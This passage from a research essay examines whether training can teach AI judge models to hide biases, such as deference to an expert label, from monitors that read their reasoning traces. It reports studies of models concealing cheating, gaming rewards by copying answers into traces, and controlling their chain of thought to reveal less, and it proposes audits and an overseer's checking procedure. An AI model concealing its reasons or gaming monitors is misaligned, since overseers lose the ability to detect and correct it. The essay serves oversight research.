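The constraint repairs much of the problem, but the monitor still misses more than six in ten of the remaining cheats when it is on. Most of the improvement comes from the model producing more of the traces that lead to correct code, and its reasoning discloses cheating only somewhat more often. With the defect-concealing model, the same method cut denials from 55.6% to 24.5% and raised the share that a monitor caught to 93.1%.

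This would help less with a biased judge. Suppose the judge always favours the answer with the expert label and praises its clarity. Anyone who reads the praise can predict the verdict, so the trace may earn a high reward without mentioning the label. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace must carry information about the output to be useful to a monitor, but that this isn't enough. Their analysis also assumes that the monitor is looking for a property of the output, such as whether the code cheats. They are unsure whether it extends to properties of the process that produced the output. A label's influence on a verdict is a property of that process.

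### How a judge's trace comes under pressure

If training penalises a judge for being candid, this is probably a side effect of choices that developers made for other reasons, since few would do it deliberately.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains why developers want to reward judges for giving human-like reasons. Models rarely reached the right answer to a maths problem through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible answers. When they had only two responses to choose between, they often picked the one people preferred but gave a flawed critique. The Qwen team's combined reward targets this problem by rewarding critiques that match human ones. Such rewards usually apply to the reasons in the final output, but the evidence on output training suggests that they could also change the reasoning trace.

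Developers also penalise long reasoning to reduce cost. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes length penalties as a primary way to make reasoning cheaper. Judges are obvious candidates, since a single training run can require a million verdicts. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, 200 steps of training with a length penalty lowered gpt-oss-120b's combined score for coverage and legibility from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on hard science questions, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broader exam. These drops are modest, but the score doesn't measure whether a trace mentions what influenced the answer. A remark such as "I am inclined to trust the expert" adds length without helping the judge reach its verdict, so it may be among the first things a length penalty removes.

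Many judges also begin by imitating another model's traces. The judges in *Reward Reasoning Model* did, as did those that Liu and colleagues trained from a gold-standard judge. This step is optional. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents one judge that learned by reinforcement learning alone and another that also used a small set of examples from a stronger model. If developers select examples for how well reasoned they look, they will tend to drop traces that reveal a bad reason for the verdict, such as deference to a label, and the new judge will start from a collection with few or no such traces. Baker and colleagues note that later training could reinforce less monitorable traces introduced at this stage.

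Rules about how the reasoning should look range from harmless to risky. *MR. Judge* (2025), which trains judges for images and text, uses

reward = 0.9 × verdict reward + 0.1 × format reward

where the format reward is 1 if the judge puts its text inside the right tags. *JudgeLRM* (2025) has a similar reward for structure. A trace that admits to following the label and one that hides it earn the same for their tags, so these rules should be close to independent of the verdict. Rules about content are riskier. A company that shows traces to customers may want them to comply with its policies and look professional. There are also good reasons to want readable traces. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, both trained on outcomes, often mixed nonsense phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning before a perfectly coherent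 answer. But if the model that scores readability also marks down reasoning that looks unprincipled, the judge loses reward for admitting to a bias.

Finally, a developer can put pressure on traces without including them in any reward. Suppose a team trains ten judges that all follow the expert label equally often. The traces of six disclose this and the traces of the other four don't. The team reads the traces, discards the six and releases one of the others. No judge has learned to hide anything, but the selection guarantees that the released judge's traces don't disclose its bias. Baker and colleagues describe a weaker form of this in OpenAI's own training, where engineers fixed the flaws that the trace monitor had revealed. Exploits that the monitor missed remained available, and training could gradually reinforce them, though the researchers had seen no evidence that it did.

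### Does a judge have anything to hide?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a judge learns to hide its reasons when training penalises them. The evidence comes from models that write code, solve problems or answer customers, and there are arguments for and against applying it to judges.

A coding model hides its cheating because cheating earns a reward that it couldn't earn honestly. A judge may have no such incentive. In the pairs that Whitehouse and colleagues built for J1, one answer is worse by construction, so a judge gains nothing by following a label attached at random. Rewarding good reasons then also favours right verdicts, because a judge that finds the wrong figure in an answer has both the best reason and the right verdict. The Qwen team's judges did become more accurate when the reward included their reasons.

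That argument holds only if the answer key is free of the bias. Many judges learn from people's preferences, and people favour some answers for reasons they wouldn't defend. Suppose that on hard pairs, a judge relying on its own reading matches people's choices 60% of the time. If it followed the expert label instead, it would match them 70% of the time, because those people also saw the label and trusted it. The developer deducts 0.2 from the reward whenever the trace gives the label as a reason. The table shows the average reward for each way of judging.

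| | People's choices lean towards the label | Labels attached at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the label | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Follow it and admit it | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Follow it silently | 0.70 | 0.50 |

When the labels are random, the judge gets the most reward by ignoring them, and it would do so without the penalty. When people's choices lean towards the label, the penalty means the judge gets the most reward by following the label without saying so. Before the developer introduced the penalty, the judge lost no reward by admitting the influence. The penalty is therefore safe mainly when the judge already has reason to ignore the labels, so it isn't needed.

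The expert label makes the example simple, but length, flattery and a confident tone are more likely to influence real preference data. With these features, rewarding human-like reasons can cause the same conflict even when training penalises nothing by name. For example, someone who prefers the longer answer may sincerely explain that it is more thorough. A judge trained to match both the choice and the explanation learns to favour longer answers and describe them as more thorough.

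The Qwen team's reward can also penalise candour, because it is higher when the reasons that match the experts' come early in the list. Suppose a judge's first and third reasons match two of the experts' four, for a score of 0.42. If the judge truthfully adds "this answer is longer" at the top, its matching reasons move down to second and fourth place, and the score falls to (1/2 + 2/4) / 4 = 0.25. Adding the same remark at the bottom would not change the score. But the instructions ask for the most important reason first, so admitting a bias lowers the score most when that bias was the main reason for the verdict.

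This worry is limited because a penalty can suppress only what a judge writes down. If length sways the judge in its activations but never appears in the trace, there is nothing to penalise, and the overseer is no worse off than before. The overseer therefore loses the most when a judge's trace is fairly candid, as when DeepSeek-R1 reasons openly about what the majority prefers.

A direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could train two judges on the same preference data, in which the choices tend to favour answers with an expert label, and penalise one judge for citing the label as a reason. They would then swap the labels on new pairs and measure how much each judge's verdicts shift and how often it acknowledges the label. If both figures are lower for the penalised judge, the penalty has reduced the bias. If the penalised judge never acknowledges the label but its verdicts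 shift as much as the other judge's, it has learned to follow the label without mentioning it.

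## Proposals for keeping a judge's reasoning unoptimised and readable

A developer who fears that a penalty will teach a judge to hide the expert label can exclude the judge's trace from the reward. Most proposals for protecting traces start with this exclusion but differ in who may read the trace and what the reader may do with it.

The best-known case for keeping reasoning readable is the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They call readable traces a "fragile" opportunity because a developer could lose them through training choices made for unrelated reasons. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it, but they don't propose a fixed rule.

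### Hiding the trace from every grader

A grader is any program or language model that scores a model's work during training. Under the strictest proposal, the training software removes the trace before passing anything to a grader. This has no drawback for a judge trained with a plain outcome reward, since the grader only compares the verdict with a known answer. But a developer who wants more than correct verdicts can't use graders to reward careful checking or penalise gibberish in the trace, and gives up the early drop in cheating that Baker and colleagues saw when they penalised traces.

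OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes an "ongoing commitment" to keep direct optimisation pressure off the traces of its frontier reasoning models. Such commitments are easy to break by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the non-profit research group Redwood Research, reports that a technical error exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate one had already exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's traces. In the same piece, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then disclosed that its own graders had seen traces too. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports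 that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood suggests two audits. In the first, a person reads 100 random examples of exactly what the reward program received. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.92^100, or over 99.9%. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%, and the person would have to read about 30,000 examples for a 95% chance of finding one. In the second audit, which is easier to automate, a program changes only the trace in a finished episode and computes the reward again. For a judge, it could insert "I am going with the expert" and keep the verdict the same. If the reward changes by more than it does when the grader scores the same episode twice, the trace is affecting the reward.

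OpenAI investigated whether the exposure did harm. Access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence and estimates that it removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is that training could suppress content that rarely appears in the reasoning. In Redwood's hypothetical case, the trace mentions a bad motive in one of every 1,000 exposed episodes, and the grader marks the model down only then. Since 1.5% of all episodes are exposed, this happens in 15 episodes per million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) No average score would reveal the penalty, but over a very long training run it might still teach the model to stop mentioning the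 motive. A judge that occasionally mentions an author's reputation could learn to stop mentioning it in the same way.

### Rewarding only the verdict and the rationale

The Qwen team's combined reward made judges more accurate by rewarding the reasons in their final output. A developer who wants that gain without grading the trace can show graders only the verdict and the rationale. The rationale then becomes weaker evidence of what led the judge to its verdict, because training has favoured reasons that graders score highly. An overseer can still check the rationale's argument against the two answers.

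This proposal fails if rewards on the final output spill over into the trace. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a simple test for this. A model must work out whether an object will activate a detector, then give its answer with a brief explanation. Training penalises the word "detector" only in the output. If the word also becomes rarer in the trace, the penalty has spilled over.

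Redwood writes that researchers have observed such spillover, and that it may well have affected OpenAI's traces more than the small amount of accidental grading did. It therefore warns against focusing too much on keeping graders away from traces. In the piece on Anthropic, one of its researchers guesses that Claude models don't sharply separate thinking from answering and sometimes think in the answer, so training the answers also trains the thinking.

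Some spillover from the rationale to the trace is harmless. If graders reward rationales for pointing out a wrong figure, for example, the judge learns to check figures in its trace. To prevent harmful spillover, a developer could have a second model write the rationale from the judge's trace, so that rewards for the rationale never change the judge. Using a second model costs more, and the rewards would push that model to give a more respectable account than the trace supports.

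### Summaries for users and raw traces for auditors

A reasoning trace that hasn't been optimised may contain things a company doesn't want its customers to see. In March 2025, OpenAI recommended leaving traces unrestricted and having a separate model summarise or sanitise them for users. This removes the main commercial reason for training traces to look presentable, but it means that customers of hosted Claude and GPT models have to use an open-weight judge if they want the raw trace.

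A provider could tell the summariser to keep every mention of authorship, popularity and anything else a judge should disregard, so that overseers still see these remarks. Because the provider has both the full reasoning and the summaries, it could also measure and publish how often the summaries keep them. If 75% of the traces in which the label swayed the judge mention its influence, and the summaries keep 80% of those mentions, the customer sees the influence mentioned in 60% of the cases where it occurred.

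Under a related proposal, the developer keeps raw traces for audit only. People or models read them to look for problems, but the developer never uses their findings in a reward. The developer has to pay for storage and staff and protect any private material repeated in the traces. Discarding every judge whose traces mention a bias would favour judges whose traces leave it out. The developer would do better to repair the training data, for instance by attaching labels at random, and then measure the verdict shift again on fresh pairs. If the shift has fallen, the repair has worked, regardless of what the new traces contain.

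### A public record of training

Overseers can't tell from a trace how training shaped it, so they depend on what developers disclose. A useful record for a judge would cover

- whether any grader saw the traces;
- whether training penalised their length;
- whose traces the judge first learned to imitate, and how the developer selected them;
- how the developer chose the version it released.

Writing this down takes little effort, but publishing it may reveal commercial secrets. Redwood found it very hard to estimate how much OpenAI's accident mattered, partly because the amount of reinforcement learning in a frontier model is confidential. It also had to accept several of OpenAI's claims without seeing the evidence. Redwood thought the published case would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting only favourable results.

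OpenAI published more in 2026 than before, releasing datasets and code from its monitorability tests and adding results to the system cards (safety reports) of models going back to o3. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment.

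Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 to give four outside assessors some access. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. OpenAI may ask the assessors to leave confidential information out of their reports, but it may not ask them to omit a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

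None of these measures is specific to judges. Someone who trains a judge from an open-weight model can document that final stage of training thoroughly and still know little about how earlier training affected the reasoning traces.

### Shorter traces and better control

A developer could follow all of these proposals and still get traces that contain little useful information. Besides the drop in monitorability, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its trace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, including more that are empty or nearly empty. Among longer traces of equal length, most of the difference between the models disappeared.

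The gap stayed open in two tests, one of which uses a cue that resembles the expert label. In "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", the added cue shifts Astra's answers, but even its longer traces present what looks like an independent argument. Astra's final answers in this test, however, cite the cue more often than Sol's do. An overseer who read only the traces, because they are supposed to be closer to the computation, would have missed these admissions, so it is worth searching both the traces and the final answers.

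OpenAI also tests whether models can control their reasoning traces on request. It paired benchmark questions with instructions such as using only lowercase letters in the trace or avoiding certain words, and counted how often the models complied. The first 13 models it tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning made control worse, and one small model's score fell more than tenfold while it trained on mathematics. OpenAI regarded the low scores as good news, because a model that can't control its trace when asked may also be unable to keep a motive out of it.

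Astra controls its reasoning trace much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about what to write in its trace 60.9% of the time. Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the trivia question it had been asked, Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its trace, then answered correctly. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to control their traces more fully also revealed less to monitors.

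These tests measure how well a model follows an instruction, and a judge doesn't need that skill to leave out a label it never put into words. The skill matters when something favours hiding the label, such as a penalty in training or a line in the prompt that forbids discussing authorship. Earlier models might have failed to follow that line in their traces. A model like Astra would probably follow it, but its verdicts might still depend on the label as much as before.

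Changes in model design also threaten the readability of a judge's reasoning, and no rule about graders can prevent this. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing a word. The experts Fortune quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

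### Training for informative traces

Anwar and colleagues argue that a trained trace can be better than an untrained one. In two environments in their information-theory paper, traces became misleading even though no reward depended on them. They propose rewarding traces that make the model's own output easy to predict.

Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output and Y the property that a monitor is looking for. Let δ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the trace as well as the prompt. The researchers prove that

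0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information the trace adds about Y for a reader who already has the prompt. If the trace adds only 0.005 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), no monitor can gain more than √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The reward doesn't raise this quantity directly, because developers may not know which Y will matter. It raises the information about the whole output, which has two parts:

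I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Training can therefore meet its objective while adding information only to the second part, which covers features of the output that are irrelevant to the monitor's task.

The results were still encouraging. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with a reward that included a monitor's approval, which had previously led models to learn to fool the monitor. With the new reward added, the model stopped cheating on programming tasks, and cheating never became common on maths problems. When the model translated theorems into Lean, it cheated much less but didn't stop entirely. Coverage, on the scale from 0 to 4, rose from 1.67 to 2.60 for the programs and from 0.97 to 2.47 for the theorems, with almost no loss of legibility. For programs and maths, the monitor ended up nearly as accurate as under an "oracle" reward, which requires the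 true labels because it rewards the model whenever the monitor reaches the right conclusion.

A model could game the new reward by copying its answer into the trace. To test this, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on hard science questions, sometimes with a prompt explaining that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. With that prompt, 55.1% of traces contained at least two copies of the answer, compared with 3.8% under the standard prompt. The researchers conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward, mainly because another model classified only about 1% of the traces as deliberate attempts. That conclusion seems generous, because under the same prompt the measured information was about a quarter higher and coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52, as would be expected if the model were gaming the reward without stating an intention to. However, the researchers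 did not run a control with that prompt and an ordinary reward, so the prompt alone may have caused some of the copying.

The oracle reward could help more with judges, because a judge's trace can predict the verdict without mentioning an expert label that swayed it. A developer could attach expert labels at random, swap them to see which verdicts change, and reward the judge whenever a monitor reading its trace correctly identifies whether the label swayed the verdict. The judge would then be rewarded for admitting the label's influence. But although it would learn to be candid about the cues the developer planted, it might be no more candid about the influence of length or flattery.

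### Checks that don't need the trace

An overseer can learn a lot about a judge from its verdicts alone. The simplest check is to swap the answers' order or labels and count how many verdicts change. Averaging over both orders also improves accuracy on most tasks. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks and found that averaging raised their mean accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5%. On one benchmark, however, it lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, because the preference for a position had partly masked a preference for longer answers. Since removing one bias can expose another, a judge that passes a swap test for order still needs tests for labels and length.

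Swap tests show whether a cue affects a judge's verdicts, but a judge can ignore every cue and still be wrong. To measure accuracy, the overseer needs pairs with a known better answer, mixed in with the ordinary work and kept out of training. The expert label should be on the worse answer in half of these pairs. If a judge is right on 92 of 100 pairs when the label is on the better answer and on 70 of 100 when it is on the worse one, its overall accuracy of 81% does not show the 22-point difference the label makes. The method works best for facts, mathematics and code, because essays rarely have a known better answer.

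An overseer with access to a judge's activations can also use probes. Business Today reported that OpenAI already uses them as the first layer of its monitoring for agents. Mukherjee and Sitaram left the judges unchanged and trained probes on their activations to predict which answer human labellers preferred. They tested the probes on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. The judges' own verdicts, averaged over both answer orders, agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the probes agreed with them 84.6% of the time.

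Much of that gap comes from how the benchmark was built. The better answer is usually the shorter one, so always choosing the shorter answer scores 0.799. After the researchers controlled for length and eight other surface features, the probes scored 0.686, compared with 0.507 for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the activations contain some information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

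The benefit also depends on the task, and was largest where length predicted the human labels well. On JudgeBench, where length predicts almost nothing, the probes did no better than averaging over both orders, and they gave no advantage when judges scored single answers against a rubric. A probe needs human labels for the kind of comparison being judged. Probes applied to a judge that had contributed no labels raised agreement by 0.08 on LLMBar but lowered it slightly on two other benchmarks. Customers of a hosted judge can't use probes, because they don't have its activations. The judges also appear to have gone straight from the two answers to a verdict, so the results may not carry over to judges that reason first.

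A successful probe doesn't show why the judge chose as it did. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that the activations contain information about the better answer, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used that information to decide. Their experiments support the first two. Switching off a few attention heads (components that move information between words) reduced the preference for a position by 33 to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. They also removed the preference for length, but agreement with the human labels didn't change. If someone removed the expert label's influence in the same way, the judge would ignore the label, but they would still have to check whether it judged well.

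### An acceptance procedure for the expert's answer

In the sunlight example, the first answer gives about eight minutes, the second gives 18 and carries the expert label, and the judge picks the second. An overseer could handle this verdict and others like it as follows. The first three steps are needed once for each judge and type of task. The rest are needed for each verdict, or for a random sample if the judge is producing a million rewards for training.

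1. **Find out how the developer trained the judge.** If graders scored its traces, or nobody knows whether they did, a trace that doesn't mention the label counts for nothing. A trace that admits relying on the label still counts against the verdict.
2. **Measure the label's effect.** Run 300 typical pairs with the label on one answer and then on the other. Repeat some runs unchanged to see how many verdicts change by chance. If none of the 300 changes when the labels swap, the true rate is probably below 1%. If some do, count how many of their traces admit relying on the label, which gives the judge's admission rate.
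3. **Test the judge on pairs with known answers,** with the label on the wrong answer. Decide beforehand what accuracy the task requires, and don't use the judge if it falls short.
4. **Remove the label and ask again,** with the answers in both orders. Suppose the judge now picks the eight-minute answer both times. Then the label probably decided the original verdict, and the overseer should reject it. If the two orders give different verdicts, a person should decide. Length and tone are harder to remove than a label, but another model can rewrite the answers to match, provided that someone checks that the facts survived.
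5. **Check the deciding fact independently.** Here a single division rules out the 18-minute answer. A judge that had picked that answer in every run of step 4 would fail at this point.
6. **Read the trace and the rationale beside the question and both answers.** If the provider offers only a summary, read that. Reject the verdict if it rests on the author's standing, on a rule that nobody gave the judge, or on a false claim about either answer. If none of these appears, give that as much weight as the admission rate from step 2 justifies, which may be very little.
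7. **Accept the verdict only if it has passed steps 4 to 6.** Otherwise a person decides. People should also judge a random sample of the accepted pairs again, without the labels and before seeing the judge's reasons. When the provider changes the model, start again from step 1.
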